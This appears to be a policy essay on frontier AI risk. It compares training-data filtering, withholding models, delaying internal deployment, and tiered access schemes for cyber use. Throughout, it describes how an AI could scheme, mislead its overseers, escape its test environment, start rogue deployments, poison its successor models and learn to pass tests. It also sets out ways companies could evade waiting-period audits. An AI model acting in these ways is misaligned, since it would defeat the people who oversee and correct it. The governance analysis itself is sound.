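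The details of a filter also affect how well it works. When Chen and colleagues added a second check by the classifier that had scored best in their preliminary tests, the filtered model did slightly better on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found an implementation of filtering ineffective on that model. The paper adds that such comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data a company removed. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

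Filtering became more effective as models grew, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. When Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens, their largest model performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Maiwald and colleagues found that enlarging a filtered protein model brought only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% of the improvement for other proteins. However, the largest language model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

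Resistance to fine-tuning matters most when somebody has stolen the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could undo earlier safeguards added after training. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, quickly failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Their filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing for somebody who already had suitable data.

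Obtaining the data may be the larger obstacle to restoring what a developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely hazardous material could be harder to assemble. For proteins, however, most of the relevant sequences are public. A government able to steal a frontier model could probably afford to restore the missing capabilities, whereas an amateur with a leaked copy might not know how.

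### A missing capability and a guarded one

Anthropic has tried to weaken the cyber skills of a model it released. In announcing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities during training. Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz judged the new model to be more capable than its predecessor overall but about the same in cyber skills. This would be expected if the weakening had worked, but it isn't proof, since cyber skills might have improved little anyway.

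The public got Opus 4.7 as a substitute for Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview still existed and could still be stolen or misused internally. A developer can reduce those risks through substitution only by training the narrower model instead of the dangerous one.

In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable 5 user asked about certain risky topics, an automatic system passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain requests about cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation. The user got a less capable model for those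 requests, but the stronger one was still on the company's servers.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, are again one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations. In workplace safety terms, Fable's safeguards are engineering controls around a hazard that still exists. Somebody who stole the weights behind Fable 5.2 would therefore have the full capability of Mythos 5.2.

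The two approaches also call for different evidence. A developer relying on safeguards has to show that users cannot get past them, while one that says its model lacks a capability should show that determined fine-tuning does not bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues regard that result as strong evidence that the capability is really absent.

A developer could combine the approaches by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, as Rathi and Radford suggest. It would not have to pay for two full training runs, because it could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing material. The complete model would still be worth stealing, but it could stay on a few well-guarded machines while the filtered one served everybody else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive knowledge out of the weights, in a database that the model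 can consult only when it is working for a trusted user, so that a thief would need the database as well as the weights.

### Objections

Some of the knowledge that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. Frontier Model Forum points out that the same data on pathogens can help people develop vaccines or make a disease worse, and that removing all such material would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Filters also remove harmless material by mistake. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Token-level filtering removes less harmless material, and O'Brien and colleagues limited the damage by replacing the documents they removed with safer scientific ones. Their models still did well on general tests, but such tests cannot show whether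 a virologist would find the models less useful.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking made the models fail even with the answer in the prompt, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team argues that a person who can find the dangerous text through a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a model that mainly recalls facts, but less so for a frontier model, which can explain a difficult paper to a beginner and work out what went wrong in an experiment.

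A strong model might also infer information that was left out of its training data, for instance by combining general chemistry with optimisation techniques from another field. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to still be useful in that case, because the model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, giving a monitoring system more to detect. Monitoring helps when the model runs on the developer's servers, but a thief would run a stolen copy without it.

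Filtering training data suits biology better than coding or autonomy, and this is the objection that matters most for the choice between training and withholding. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely intertwined with beneficial ones, such as offensive hacking and cyber defence. A good programmer already has much of what a hacker needs, and developers build the ability to work alone on long tasks largely through reinforcement learning, so there is no obvious set of documents to remove.

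These are also the skills behind many of the dangers that arise before release. Knowing less virology would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because what they needed was the ability to break into computers. Filtering can therefore make a stolen model less useful for biological weapons but do little to stop a model from escaping its test environment or deceiving the staff who use it. Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, but they did not test this. To limit autonomy, a developer would more likely need a smaller training run, less reinforcement learning or a system that does not take actions, and would give up more of what customers pay for.

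*Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, raises a different objection, that data filtering can also suppress historical facts or political viewpoints. Making filters cheap and accurate has this drawback whatever a particular developer uses them for.

Finally, general models may outcompete narrower ones, because a company selling specialized models has to build and maintain several, while a rival with a general model maintains only one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, training without any filtering can work best. The paper is about removing low-quality text, so it bears only indirectly on hazardous topics, but it suggests that the richest developers may lose some performance by discarding almost any data.

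Anthropic showed with Opus 4.7 that a company can sell a model weaker than its best. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 still beat OpenAI's and Google's models on several important benchmarks. But less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model at Mythos's level. A developer would probably lose few customers by leaving out detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. It would lose far more by leaving out the coding skill that makes a model good at hacking, because coding is one of the main reasons customers buy these models.

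## The case for keeping a trained model inside the company

A developer that wants to keep the coding skill can train the full model and let only its own staff use it. Anthropic and OpenAI employees were debating such a policy in late 2026. The company gives up sales but still has a model that writes software, runs experiments and searches for security flaws. Nobody outside the company can ask it for help with an attack.

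### What a company gains

If a model has no outside users, the public cannot get round its safeguards, and rivals cannot distil it because they never see its outputs. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, argues mostly for early release, but concedes that releasing a model speeds up other developers' research and that this is plausibly the biggest drawback.

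Holding a model back is also easier to undo than releasing it. A company that withholds a model in January can still put it on sale in March. If it releases the model and regrets it, it can shut off access, but it cannot undo an attack that a user has already carried out or take back outputs that a rival has already trained on. Governments have a similar problem. After the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable in June 2026, Sherman (2026) noted in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that such controls have historically been far less effective for software and data than for physical goods.

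Delaying a model's release leaves time to test it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside the company while staff test and refine them. Staff who use a model for real work may also notice faults that it hides in tests. The AI Futures essay gives this point some weight, but would rather see companies try their models first in settings with lower stakes than AI research. The extra time does little to reassure outsiders who cannot check the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that outside evaluators could not verify whether OpenAI's model was safe to release, which left the public to rely on the company's word.

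Meanwhile, the model can help with defence. AI Frontiers calls the months before release an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms could use the new model to find and patch flaws before attackers get anything similar. Those firms would need access, but a developer could do some of this work itself and report the flaws it finds. Its safety researchers could use the model too. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output from using Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, but even half that increase could help a safety team do a lot in a few months.

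A company could permanently withhold its frontier models, so that defenders inside always had better models than attackers outside. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this may be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. But it would be very expensive and require discipline. If the company later gave in and released its best model, society would have to cope with a large, sudden jump in capability.

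### How long models stay inside, and what outsiders learn

Anthropic deployed the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Select partners received Mythos Preview about six weeks later, in April. The public had no model at that level until Fable 5 went on sale in June, more than three months after Anthropic's staff had one. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use the most powerful systems internally for months before release. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never be released.

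Outsiders learned some things about Mythos while they could not use it. By about the start of April, the newsletter *AI #162* was discussing Anthropic's decision to keep the model internal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in cyber capabilities before any public release. Anthropic also said that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Companies usually reveal less about an unreleased model, but these disclosures still omit much of what outsiders would need to judge the danger, such as how long the model works without human direction and how many of its changes to the training code a human expert reviews.

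The information also arrives late. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company as of 15 July. Mowshowitz wrote in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

Evaluators with special access see more evidence, but cannot always publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

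Some officials also know more about unreleased models than the public does. In *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that the National Security Agency's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

### What internal use leaves open

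An unreleased model can still do harm, and keeping it internal adds to the danger in some ways. A thief gains more from a model that nobody can buy. AI Frontiers points out that a foreign government that wants to reach the frontier, not just follow close behind, would have to steal models while they are still internal.

An intruder could alter the model instead of copying it. Developers modify internal models often, which gives a saboteur more chances to insert hidden behavior. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agents", models that can pass safety tests but misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

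A model could also turn harmful without a saboteur. Acharya and Delaney expect that future internal models could learn harmful behaviours and make rogue copies of themselves on company servers, leak themselves outside the company or corrupt successor models. METR observed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before its release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Companies may also protect internal models less well than public ones. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that developers have often not deployed safeguards internally.

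*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by Stix and Pistillo of the safety lab Apollo Research, develops two scenarios. In one, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its AI research, and possibly to replace its safety researchers. This work requires access to code and computing power, which the model can then use to pursue its own goals. If it has also replaced the safety researchers, the people who might have caught it are no longer checking. Keeping the model internal does not prevent this, because the model never needs to reach a customer.

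In the other scenario, the model may do exactly what its owners want. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company. A company that automates their work can build a better model, which speeds up work on the next one, so the leading company extends its lead. Stix and Pistillo call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. If it leads to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, a few people inside one company could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. The primer warns that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

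Withholding a model makes this kind of power harder to resist, since rivals, regulators and journalists have no comparable system. Insiders could also shape the model to serve themselves. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats takeover by a misaligned AI and takeover by an AI loyal to a small group as much the same process, except that the group's AI would be doing what someone wants.

The company also has a commercial reason to keep the model to itself. AI Frontiers asks why a company would sell competitors a tool that could speed up their research. This motive makes it hard for outsiders to tell caution from self-interest. Mowshowitz, for example, thought Anthropic might be holding back Model 2 because it specialised in internal tasks, because it was too dangerous, or because releasing it would help other developers catch up. But a company that needs revenue from customers to pay for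 its computing power cannot withhold all its models for long.

AI research is already getting faster. METR's central estimate, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. A company that withholds a model for safety but uses it to build the next one may therefore have less time to make the next one safe, unless it also delays internal use. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's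 early-warning threshold.

### The argument that secrecy adds risk

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It describes an AI that does research inside a company and builds a stronger successor, which the company then releases. If the successor is able and willing to take over, the catastrophe happens after release. Safety checks concentrated at release may still come too late to correct the successor's goals, because the AI that built it has already shaped them. The successor might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape, and competition would put pressure on the company to hurry.

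A long delay also leaves everyone else unprepared. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's narrative forecast, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion while public models lag months behind, which contributes to the lack of an effective response. Public release would show more people what AI can do and give outside safety researchers better models to study. According to the essay, giving access to only a few partners would miss most of these benefits.

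A company can also get outside scrutiny without releasing a model. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave him the access he needed without giving the public access to the models. Such scrutiny can find technical faults, but it does much less than release to spread power or prepare society.

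The essay's argument is weakest on misuse. It judges the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models to be quite low and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. For stronger models, it accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Release may help over several years by giving more defenders access, but that would help little if the first model to make a biological attack much easier goes on sale before the defences exist.

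### Brinton's proposal and the five-point gap

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, Brinton (2026) proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton argues that the lag between internal and public models makes AI development less transparent and intensifies the race between developers. The rule would not be enough to pace AI progress by itself, but Brinton thinks it would be clear, would not ruin the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

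To measure the lag, Brinton used a chart from METR's assessment that places Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fits the public index to results from 59 benchmarks. It cannot simply average them, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Instead, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

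expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and do better on easier benchmarks. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes titled *Epoch AI* on the Mythos Preview system card. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones.

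METR's chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton calculated that the daily gap between internal and public capability averaged about five points from late February, when an early Mythos Preview appeared, to late September, when a model labelled "Model 4" appeared. Brinton's variations on the calculation gave averages from 4.5 to 5.4, with the highest accounting for the period when Fable was rolled back.

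dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent trend on the same chart at about 29 points a year. At that rate, the average five-point gap would be about nine weeks of progress, and at half that rate, about four months. The gap also varied widely. dprkay noted that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. Much of the average therefore probably comes from the spring, when the public had nothing like Mythos Preview. The chart's error bars are also very wide.

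A general index can also miss the skills that matter most here. Mowshowitz reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2's lead in AI research may therefore have mattered more than its small lead on the index suggests.

Brinton's title also claims more than the case for transparency supports. A model may be unsafe for the public because criminals would use it to break into computers, yet be reasonably safe with a closely watched team doing alignment research. The rule would stop that team from using it and give the company a reason to release it too soon. The rule would also have to define "publicly released". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a company might claim that selling the guarded version entitled its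 staff to use the other.

*Beware delaying public deployment* supports a narrower version of the idea. It argues that companies should publicly release models that can fully or almost fully automate AI research before using them for that research. It adds that a model too dangerous for either use might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

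## The case for delaying internal use as well

Between training a model and releasing it, a developer decides when its own staff may start using it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is a better point to intervene than release. The essay accepts that an AI would need more ability to take over from inside a company than after a public release, but doubts that anyone could hold such a model back. Most restraint so far has still come at release. The US export controls on Claude Fable may have delayed internal use too, but the essay notes that they did not delay development.

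### Testing, staff work and building the next model

"Internal use" can mean three different activities. The first is contained testing, in which staff run the model in a sandbox to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Nobody relies on the output, so a bad result has no effect outside the sandbox as long as the sandbox works.

Staff use a model's output in their everyday work. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* gives the examples of writing security-critical code and analysing safety test results. A faulty model could introduce a security flaw or misreport a test, and the damage would remain after staff stopped using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also warns that a misaligned model might start a "rogue deployment", in which it runs inside the company but outside the company's control.

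A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults, which Apollo Research calls poisoning the successor. This damage would be the hardest to undo, because deleting the first model would not repair the second.

Ordinary staff work at an AI company overlaps a good deal with building the next model. An engineer might use the same coding assistant on the payroll system and on training code. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. He puts "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) at the other extreme, where models build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and he wants a rule that draws a line somewhere between the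 two.

### Wang's waiting period, step by step

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed such a rule on 11 November. It would work like this:

1. A legislature sets a minimum wait of X calendar days. Wang suggests starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
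3. The clock for that checkpoint starts when the developer files the hash. Until it runs out, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After X days, they may use it for other work.

Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so a developer could not file one model and later pass off another as the same. The auditor also never needs a copy of the weights, which would be another target for thieves. But the auditor can't use a hash to learn about models the developer never filed.

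The waiting period runs separately for each checkpoint. If a company filed a checkpoint every week, one would finish its wait each week after the first had cleared, and staff would work a fixed number of days behind the newest version. The wait would be most noticeable when a new model family first appeared.

If a model is already doing harm and a newly trained, corrected version could help to stop it, the auditor can make an emergency exception and authorise early use of that one checkpoint for that incident only. The body that sets the standards then confirms or revokes the decision. Wang expects X to grow because more capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that appear when many agents work together, a task runs for a long time or a model has a memory.

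Continuing to train a checkpoint does not count as using it. Wang considered blocking further training too, but gives two reasons against it. If submitting a checkpoint stopped the training run, developers would submit fewer, and testers would see less of the model's development. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the halt, ready for use once the run resumed. The first reason seems stronger. According to Apollo Research, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint. A rule that discouraged developers from submitting early checkpoints would therefore keep testers from seeing the versions they most need to see.

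### From two weeks to nine months

Amodei proposed a narrower rule at the end of November. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Lifland would prefer a longer period but thinks the experiment is worthwhile, partly as practice.

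Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has argued for slowing AI development by blocking internal deployment rather than by limiting how much computing power companies spend on research. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, say his argument is mostly about a system based on risk assessments. In such a system, when staff could use a model would presumably depend on the evidence about it rather than on a set date.

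Lifland and Dean compare a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, with two other rules. Under an X-month lag, a company may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old, or no more capable than those it had trained by X months ago. Under a freeze, it may not use models above a chosen capability level for AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had earlier suggested a nine-month lag in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026).

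| Rule | Everyday staff work | Building later models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's waiting period | Blocked | Blocked | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
| Amodei's proposed law | Allowed | Blocked | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Anthropic's trial | Allowed | Blocked | 14 days |
| Lag | Allowed | Blocked | A set number of months |
| Freeze | Allowed | Blocked above a capability level | No fixed end |

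All five allow contained testing. Amodei's rule is longer than Wang's starting point but permits more uses, because engineers could have a new model write security-critical code on its first day. Someone who mainly fears runaway self-improvement may accept that, but someone who fears a rogue deployment probably shouldn't.

dprkay estimates progress at about 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index. At that rate, a 14-day delay amounts to about one point, a 90-day delay to about seven and a nine-month delay to about 22. Anthropic's trial therefore keeps its researchers only slightly behind its best model.

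Lifland and Dean think a compute cap is about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better. Ideally they would combine them, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag or freeze has longer-term benefits. They consider the options close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible. They also distinguish an internal-only lag from one that covers outside users. Under an internal-only lag, a rival could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research while the company that made it was still waiting. Under Brinton's rule in *If it's not safe for the public*, by contrast, a company can use a model for internal research as soon as it releases the model publicly, but not before.

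### What a wait prevents

If a company delays internal use of a model and testers find a fault during the delay, the model will not yet have written any of its successor's training data. Without the delay, the company would have to find everything the model had contributed and decide what to discard.

This benefit depends on finding the fault in time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods. In 2025, METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them actively evaluating it. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, half of what the European code suggests, whereas 60 days would leave time to repeat a test that gave a worrying result. Developers can gain some time by testing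 earlier checkpoints, provided these resemble the one they later use.

A wait also slows research without stopping it, because researchers carry on with the last model they were allowed to use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would put off artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula that helps to show the size of the loss:

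software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Suppose a new model would raise a company's research labour by 50%. With computing power unchanged, this would make progress about 1.25 times as fast (1.5^0.55), so holding the model back would keep progress at about 80% of that speed. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while METR's estimate is 80%. If Tadepalli is right, waiting periods would slow progress less than METR's estimate implies, and limits on research computing would slow it more.

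### What it leaves open

The model's weights exist throughout the waiting period, and METR warned in 2025 that just storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat. A thief could use a stolen model for AI research while the developer's staff were still testing it. A developer therefore needs good security before the waiting period begins. Anthropic announced security measures alongside its trial. According to Gangwar, it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters.

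Harm also remains possible during training and testing, the two activities that Wang's rule permits. A rule about everyday use would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, for example, though better sandboxes might have. To prevent such incidents by delay, a company would have to put off the dangerous tests or the training run itself, as Anthropic did with its next pretraining run.

### Telling testing from use

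Testing whether a model can do AI research requires letting it do some research. If the model finds a way to make training 10% cheaper during the test, and the company may keep the improvement, then the company can get useful research out of the model by calling the work an evaluation. A workable rule would have to keep the products of a test out of the next model, or at least delay their use as well. It would also have to cover using a model to analyse the results of its own safety tests, which resembles testing but means that staff are relying on a model nobody has cleared.

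Checking compliance requires records of what the company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database in which a company logs each computing job, including the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the chip time. An auditor could then search for jobs in which a model whose internal use was being delayed was used for anything other than evaluations. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could do the forbidden work on chips nobody was monitoring. He argues that a rule about internal deployment needs verified accounts of how the company uses its computing power, even though the rule doesn't mention computing power.

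Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. That may be good enough for a cap on research computing, but it is less reassuring for a waiting period, because a few dozen researchers could probably get a lot of help from a forbidden model with much less than 6% of a large company's chips. Embedded evaluators, who can talk to staff and see how they work, might notice such use more easily than an auditor with a database.

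### Small upgrades

Developers improve their models continually, so they could avoid a rule for "new models" by advancing in steps too small to count. Wang proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Suppose the threshold is five points on some index and the last model to wait scored 100. A model that scores 103 may go straight into use, but its successor at 106 has to wait, because the comparison is still with 100. Once one checkpoint crosses the threshold, the rule covers the whole model family. Developers would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was exempt. The rule would not apply to models below an absolute capability floor.

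Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" doesn't specify the baseline for comparison. If the law compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, a company could gain three points at a time and never have to wait. Lifland modelled the 60-to-90-day proposal as applying to every incremental improvement, and called that assumption generous.

A waiting period tied to a model's weights doesn't cover improvements made outside them. A company can give an old checkpoint better tools, let it reason for longer or run thousands of copies together. The hash of the weights stays the same, even though the system may now do things that nobody saw during the wait. A rule could require a new wait after large changes of this kind, but an auditor would find them harder to detect than a change in the weights.

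### A fixed time or a passed test

Under Wang's rule alone, a company with alarming test results could start using the model as soon as the waiting period ended. The alternative is to wait until the model passes, and a post on Anthropic's alignment science blog describes such a process. If researchers see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. They start using the model for internal research and outside customers only once, as best they can tell, it is well aligned. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans.

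Repeated attempts at an assessment may produce a model that has learned to pass it, especially if the model can recognise a test. A developer in a hurry also has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass. A minimum waiting period is harder to manipulate, and it gives testers time to look for problems they had not thought of at the start. Requiring both, with the assessment at the end of the waiting period, works better than requiring either alone. Amodei's legislative outline comes close to this. It would require companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they began internal deployment of a new frontier model, and it would let the government block the deployment.

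### The cost to safety research

Wang's rule would let safety researchers test a new model but not use it to write code for their other experiments or to search the company's systems for flaws. The emergency exception would rarely help them, because it requires a specific incident. They would still have the previous model, so a ten-day wait would set their work back only a little, but a 90-day wait could set it back considerably.

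Amodei's version blocks only work that improves capabilities, so alignment and security teams could use the new model immediately, while the researchers building its successor waited. This gives safety work a small head start, an advantage over Wang's rule. But the people responsible for catching the model's faults may then be the first to depend on it, before anyone has finished checking it, and a scheming model would have good reason to mislead them. Early use is safest for work that people can easily verify, such as finding a security flaw that an engineer can reproduce, and riskiest when the model helps to judge whether another model is safe.

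## The case for giving access only to chosen users

Outsiders can often do more good with a powerful model than the company that trained it. Mozilla's engineers, for example, know the code of the Firefox browser far better than an AI company's staff do. Mozilla said in April that it had used a preview of Claude Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Restricted access lets Mozilla have the model first, whereas selling it to everybody would let criminals search the same code at the same time, and withholding it entirely would prevent this kind of use.

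A head start is especially valuable in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and defenders who get a capable model first can fix the flaws it finds. Once users have installed the updates, attackers who later get an equally good model can no longer exploit those flaws, so a few months of restriction can bring a lasting benefit. The developer also knows who its users are, so it can watch for misuse and cut off those responsible. It can learn from a few hundred customers where its safeguards fail or block legitimate use before it offers the model to millions.

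### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, and held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a staged release like this, a developer watches how people use a weaker version before publishing a stronger one. But OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so although it could have stopped releasing larger versions, it could not have withdrawn those already published.

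When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let approved customers send requests to the model. Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* named this arrangement and argued for it. It proposed that developers allow controlled, arm's-length interactions with a system instead of distributing copies. Developers would have to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. In a 2023 paper, Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, described a gradient of options from fully closed models through staged, hosted and interface-only access to downloadable and fully open ones. As models become more open, outsiders can study them more freely, but the developer has less control over their use. The schemes of 2026 add gradations within interface-only access by letting two customers use the same model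 under different safeguards.

### The parts of an access scheme

Since October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered security professionals three tiers of access to the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
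| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on a system to find its weak points; writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | The same for critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, they must also prove that they do offensive security work, for instance with a recognised accreditation, and attest to controls such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, but using the models for clients requires a separate application. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

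Monitoring depends on keeping records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company retains data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Some customers who were already exempt from data retention can remain so, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine afterwards. Monitoring can also happen while the model is answering. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger reasoning model reads the conversation. Flagged activity may then lead to a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who uses the same technical terms.

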